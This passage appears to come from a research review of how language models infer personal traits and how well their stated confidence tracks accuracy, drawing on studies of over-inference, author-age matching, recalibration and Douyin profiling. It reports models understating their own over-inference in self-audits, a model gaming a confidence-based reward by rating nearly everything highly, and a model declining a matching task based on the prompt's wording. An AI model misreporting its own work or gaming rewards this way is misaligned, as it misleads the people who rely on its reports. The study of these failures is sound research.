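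Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 143,616 claims about the personas in the responses and sorted them into four classes: claims that restated a fact, followed from one by a single common-sense step, rested on a stereotype, or had no basis. The last two classes count as over-inference, which ranged from 35% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%. About three quarters of the over-inferred claims had no basis. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Opus's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

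These percentages include claims that are unsupported but true, so they are not error rates. If a model guesses that the engineer lives alone and the full profile confirms it, the claim still counts as unsupported because the three facts don't show it. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the share of statements that users accept as true.

The tasks also lead models to make things up. A model asked to describe a stranger's home from a job, a climbing trip and a cat has to invent details, and 57.8% of the claims in that task went beyond the evidence. The figure was 27.0% for the birthday present task, where a model can suggest climbing gear. The judge also counted claims implied by the request as going beyond the evidence, such as that someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip.

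The models over-inferred more often about personas who fit a stereotype (44.8%) than about those who defied one (37.0%). They saw only three facts about each persona, so the difference must come from those facts. A kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds doesn't match a familiar type that a model could use to fill in other traits.

After each response, the model had to list its own claims and sort them into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, compared with 49% by the judge, and GPT-4o mini classed 20%, compared with 45%. Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its claims as over-inference, more than the judge's 43%. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to commit more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

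This correlation is uncertain, because its 95% interval (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero. It also depends heavily on two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the correlation computed from the published percentages is −0.33, which could easily arise by chance among ten models.

The audits were more useful for comparing responses from a single model. The share of claims a model flagged in each response was used to identify the responses in which the judge found more over-inference than usual. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and was at least 0.74 for nine of the twelve models. The models may differ in how strict they are, which would make the shares comparable within a model but not between models.

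However, this test ranked whole responses, not individual claims. Some of the audit's success may also come from differences between the tasks. An audit that always flagged more claims in descriptions of homes than in suggestions for presents would score above 0.5 even if it couldn't distinguish a restrained description from an invented one. Comparing only responses to the same task would show how well the audit ranks them without this effect.

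### Which answer did the 17-year-old write?

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) asked six models for numerical confidence in guesses about real people. The models had to match three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" with their writers' ages and genders. A 17-year-old boy wrote the most formal answer, which calls happiness a concept with numerous interpretations. A 28-year-old woman wrote about feeling at home, and a 45-year-old man wrote about season tickets for ice hockey.

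The accuracy and average confidence in the table come from the version that gave no background. The correlations also include three versions with a different introduction or instruction. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
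| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but its confidence in an individual answer didn't indicate whether that answer was right. Comparing models by confidence would also have been misleading, since the most confident model was the least accurate.

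The form of the question changed how certain the models appeared. When they were asked to divide 100% among the three possible writers, DeepSeek V4 spread its answers so widely that its top choice can have received no more than about 73% on average, compared with the 88% it stated when asked for a single number. Its top choice was right only 18% of the time, so the lower figure was still far too high.

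After most sessions, the researchers showed the model the right answers and asked it to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 made many errors and mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were wrong nearly as often but mentioned it in only 5 of 113 and 2 of 114. A fluent account of a mistake was therefore no sign of better judgement. DeepSeek V4 could not learn from its explanations, because every session started afresh.

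The study has over 3,000 scored responses, but they cover only three texts, on one topic and in one language. The texts were chosen because the youngest writer sounds oldest. With so few texts, misreading one with high confidence can be enough to make a model's correlation negative. The study has no human comparison, so people might do no better. It shows that current models can be confidently wrong in this way, but not how often they are.

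Even the good results depended on the format. When the models had to estimate the boy's age without a list of writers, Claude Fable 5 was right only 26% of the time, and three models were never right. An estimate counted as right if it was within three years of his age, 17, or was a range that included 17.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these two studies with earlier cases in which researchers examined some form of confidence.

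| Record and model | Standard of truth | Correct or accepted | Baseline | Behaviour of the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating profiles, GPT-3.5 | people's own answers | 76% | 62.5%, commonest answer | too high when wrong about age |
| Reddit posts, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 | researchers who read the posts | all claims with a score of 4 or 5 | none | 98% of claims scored 4 or 5 |
| Visited websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro | invented profiles | similarity of 0.45 to 0.73 | none | 0.6 to 1.0, too high for behavioural traits |
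| News comments, Ministral 8B | the user's next reaction | 54% | 61%, always "like" | 0.75 when right, 0.72 when wrong |
| The same, after training on other users | the user's next reaction | 76% | 61%, always "like" | 0.78 when right, 0.66 when wrong |
| Phone screenshots, LongNAP | the user's next actions | 17% roughly right | none | 26% roughly right in the most confident tenth |
| Emails, General User Model | the owner's judgement | 76% | 73–74%, simpler versions | too low, barely better than a constant |
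| Computer screenshots, General User Model | the user's judgement | 79% | none | too low, worse than a constant |
| ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 | the user's judgement | 72% | none | correlated at 0.41 with users' ratings |
| Three facts, 12 models | another model's reading of the facts | 51–65% within the evidence | none | ranked a model's own responses, but not the models |
| Three exam answers, six models | writers' recorded ages and genders | 23–94% | 33%, guessing | unrelated or inverse for five models |

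The strongest evidence that stated confidence can tell true inferences from false ones comes from the two systems trained on people's actual behaviour, the fine-tuned Ministral and LongNAP. GPT-5.2's result is promising for a model without that training, but the users who rated its inferences could see its confidence, which may have influenced their ratings. More than half of the cases have no baseline for accuracy.

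### Why the email system looked underconfident

The General User Model's confidence scores were mostly too low, while most other systems were overconfident. At least four features of the test pushed its result toward underconfidence, so it wasn't necessarily more cautious about people than they were.

One difference is that the prompt used by Shaikh and colleagues reserved high scores for explicit evidence, while the models in the author-age study simply gave a number from 0 to 100. Shaikh and colleagues chose stated scores over token probabilities because they expected token probabilities to be overconfident. They also note that uncomfortably accurate insights often had lower scores, which fits the prompt's instructions because such insights tend to rest on indirect evidence.

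The email system's claims were also easier to get right, because it chose what to assert. Even its simplest version was right about three quarters of the time. The models in the author-age study had to assign every text to a writer. Their average confidence varied only from 64% to 88%, while their accuracy varied from 23% to 94%, so whether a model looked overconfident depended mainly on how hard the task was for it. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both had an average confidence of about 70%, which was too low for Claude Fable 5 and far too high for Grok 4.5.

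The mailbox owners judged which statements were true, and people tend to accept vague or flattering statements about themselves. If one in ten of the accepted statements was false, the true share would be 69% instead of 76%, and the scores would look less underconfident. A judge who accepted only what the emails supported might have rejected even more statements, including some true ones.

The researchers sampled statements from across the range of confidence. If they covered the scores from 1 to 10 evenly, the average confidence in the sample was about 55%, regardless of the system's usual average. Low scores, which leave the most room for underconfidence, may then have been more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The gap between confidence and accuracy might have been smaller for the statements that the system would show a user.

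### Recalibration and training

Recalibrating GPT-3.5 against checked cases improved its Brier score on dating profiles but hardly changed its accuracy. Training on known cases can improve both calibration and accuracy, as it did for the models Schwager and colleagues trained on other users' reactions.

Such gains may shrink on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that training for calibration, combined with repeated answers, reduced calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of test. On unfamiliar kinds, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still slightly higher than the untrained model's error on familiar ones.

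Recalibration also requires many checked claims. If about 60% of the claims at some confidence level are true, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 checked claims at that level. Few people would check that many claims about themselves, so a system would have to pool checks from many users and assume that the same correction suits all of them. It would also have to keep the prompt fixed, because new wording can shift the confidence scores.

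### Voting and abstention

*Conf-Profile* tests voting and abstention on real people. The system infers age, gender, industry, occupation, education and life stage from what users of the video platform Douyin watch, search for and say about themselves. The researchers compared its inferences with 1,000 users' answers to a questionnaire.

DeepSeek-R1 profiled each user ten times to create training labels for a smaller model. The smaller model's precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 61.6% without voting, 62.0% with labels chosen by majority vote and 61.8% when more confident answers counted for more. The weighted vote did raise recall, from 74.4% to 80.7%, because the model left fewer attributes unanswered. Voting barely improved precision, as one would expect if the ten attempts often shared the same mistake.

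Discarding less confident answers had a larger effect. The final model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Keeping only the answers rated 5 raised precision from 64.8% to 77.1% but lowered recall from 84.5% to 30.4%.

Wrong answers do not appear to lower recall here, since an earlier version had 99.9% recall for age but only 72.1% precision. If so, the averages mean roughly the following.

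| Out of 100 attributes | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers kept | 58 | 31 | 11 |
| Only answers with a confidence of 5 | 28 | 8 | 64 |

The stricter rule removes 23 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the answers are used. An advertiser might prefer more answers, while an assistant acting on a user's behalf may do more harm with a wrong answer than with none.

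The confidence scores also became almost useless in one version of the training, in which the model's own current confidence determined the size of its rewards. The model learned to give high scores to nearly everything, so keeping only the answers with a 5 raised precision by just half a percentage point. The researchers avoided this in the final model by using scores fixed before this stage of training.

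A model can also abstain for reasons other than weak evidence. In the author-age study, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the texts in 15 sessions. In 12 of them, the prompt described the texts as answers from a community-college biology final. The texts were the same in every session, so the refusals depended more on that description than on how much the texts revealed.

A threshold helps only if confidence rises with accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o in that study, checking the least confident answers first would have been worse than checking answers at random.

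### Showing the evidence

Another remedy is to show what each inference is based on. *The Personalization Mirage* recommends marking each stored claim as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence or generated without evidence, but doesn't test this. It does report that when models had to list their inferences and give reasons, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect.

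That figure can't be compared with the 41.6% from the tasks, because an unsupported claim may still be correct. The models could also leave out anything they were unsure of, which is harder when they are asked to describe someone's home. The low figure is still encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the reasons made the claims more accurate.

Linked evidence lets users spot errors the model can't. The owner of a mailbox can see at once that an inferred interest comes from a phishing email, which a confidence score alone would not reveal.

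### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration can't separate true claims from false ones that have the same score. Lowering DeepSeek V4's stated confidence in the exam answers from 88% to 23% would make it match the model's accuracy, but a reader still couldn't tell which answers to believe.

Recalibration also cannot add evidence that the record lacks. In the golf example, a corrected confidence of 83% would be accurate across the group, but the system would still plan a golfing holiday for every parent who only goes to watch their child.

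Recalibration also carries over any errors in how the inferences were judged true or false. If users judge the inferences about themselves, the recalibrated score estimates how likely a user is to accept a statement. A flattering false statement could then get a higher score than an accurate but unwelcome one.
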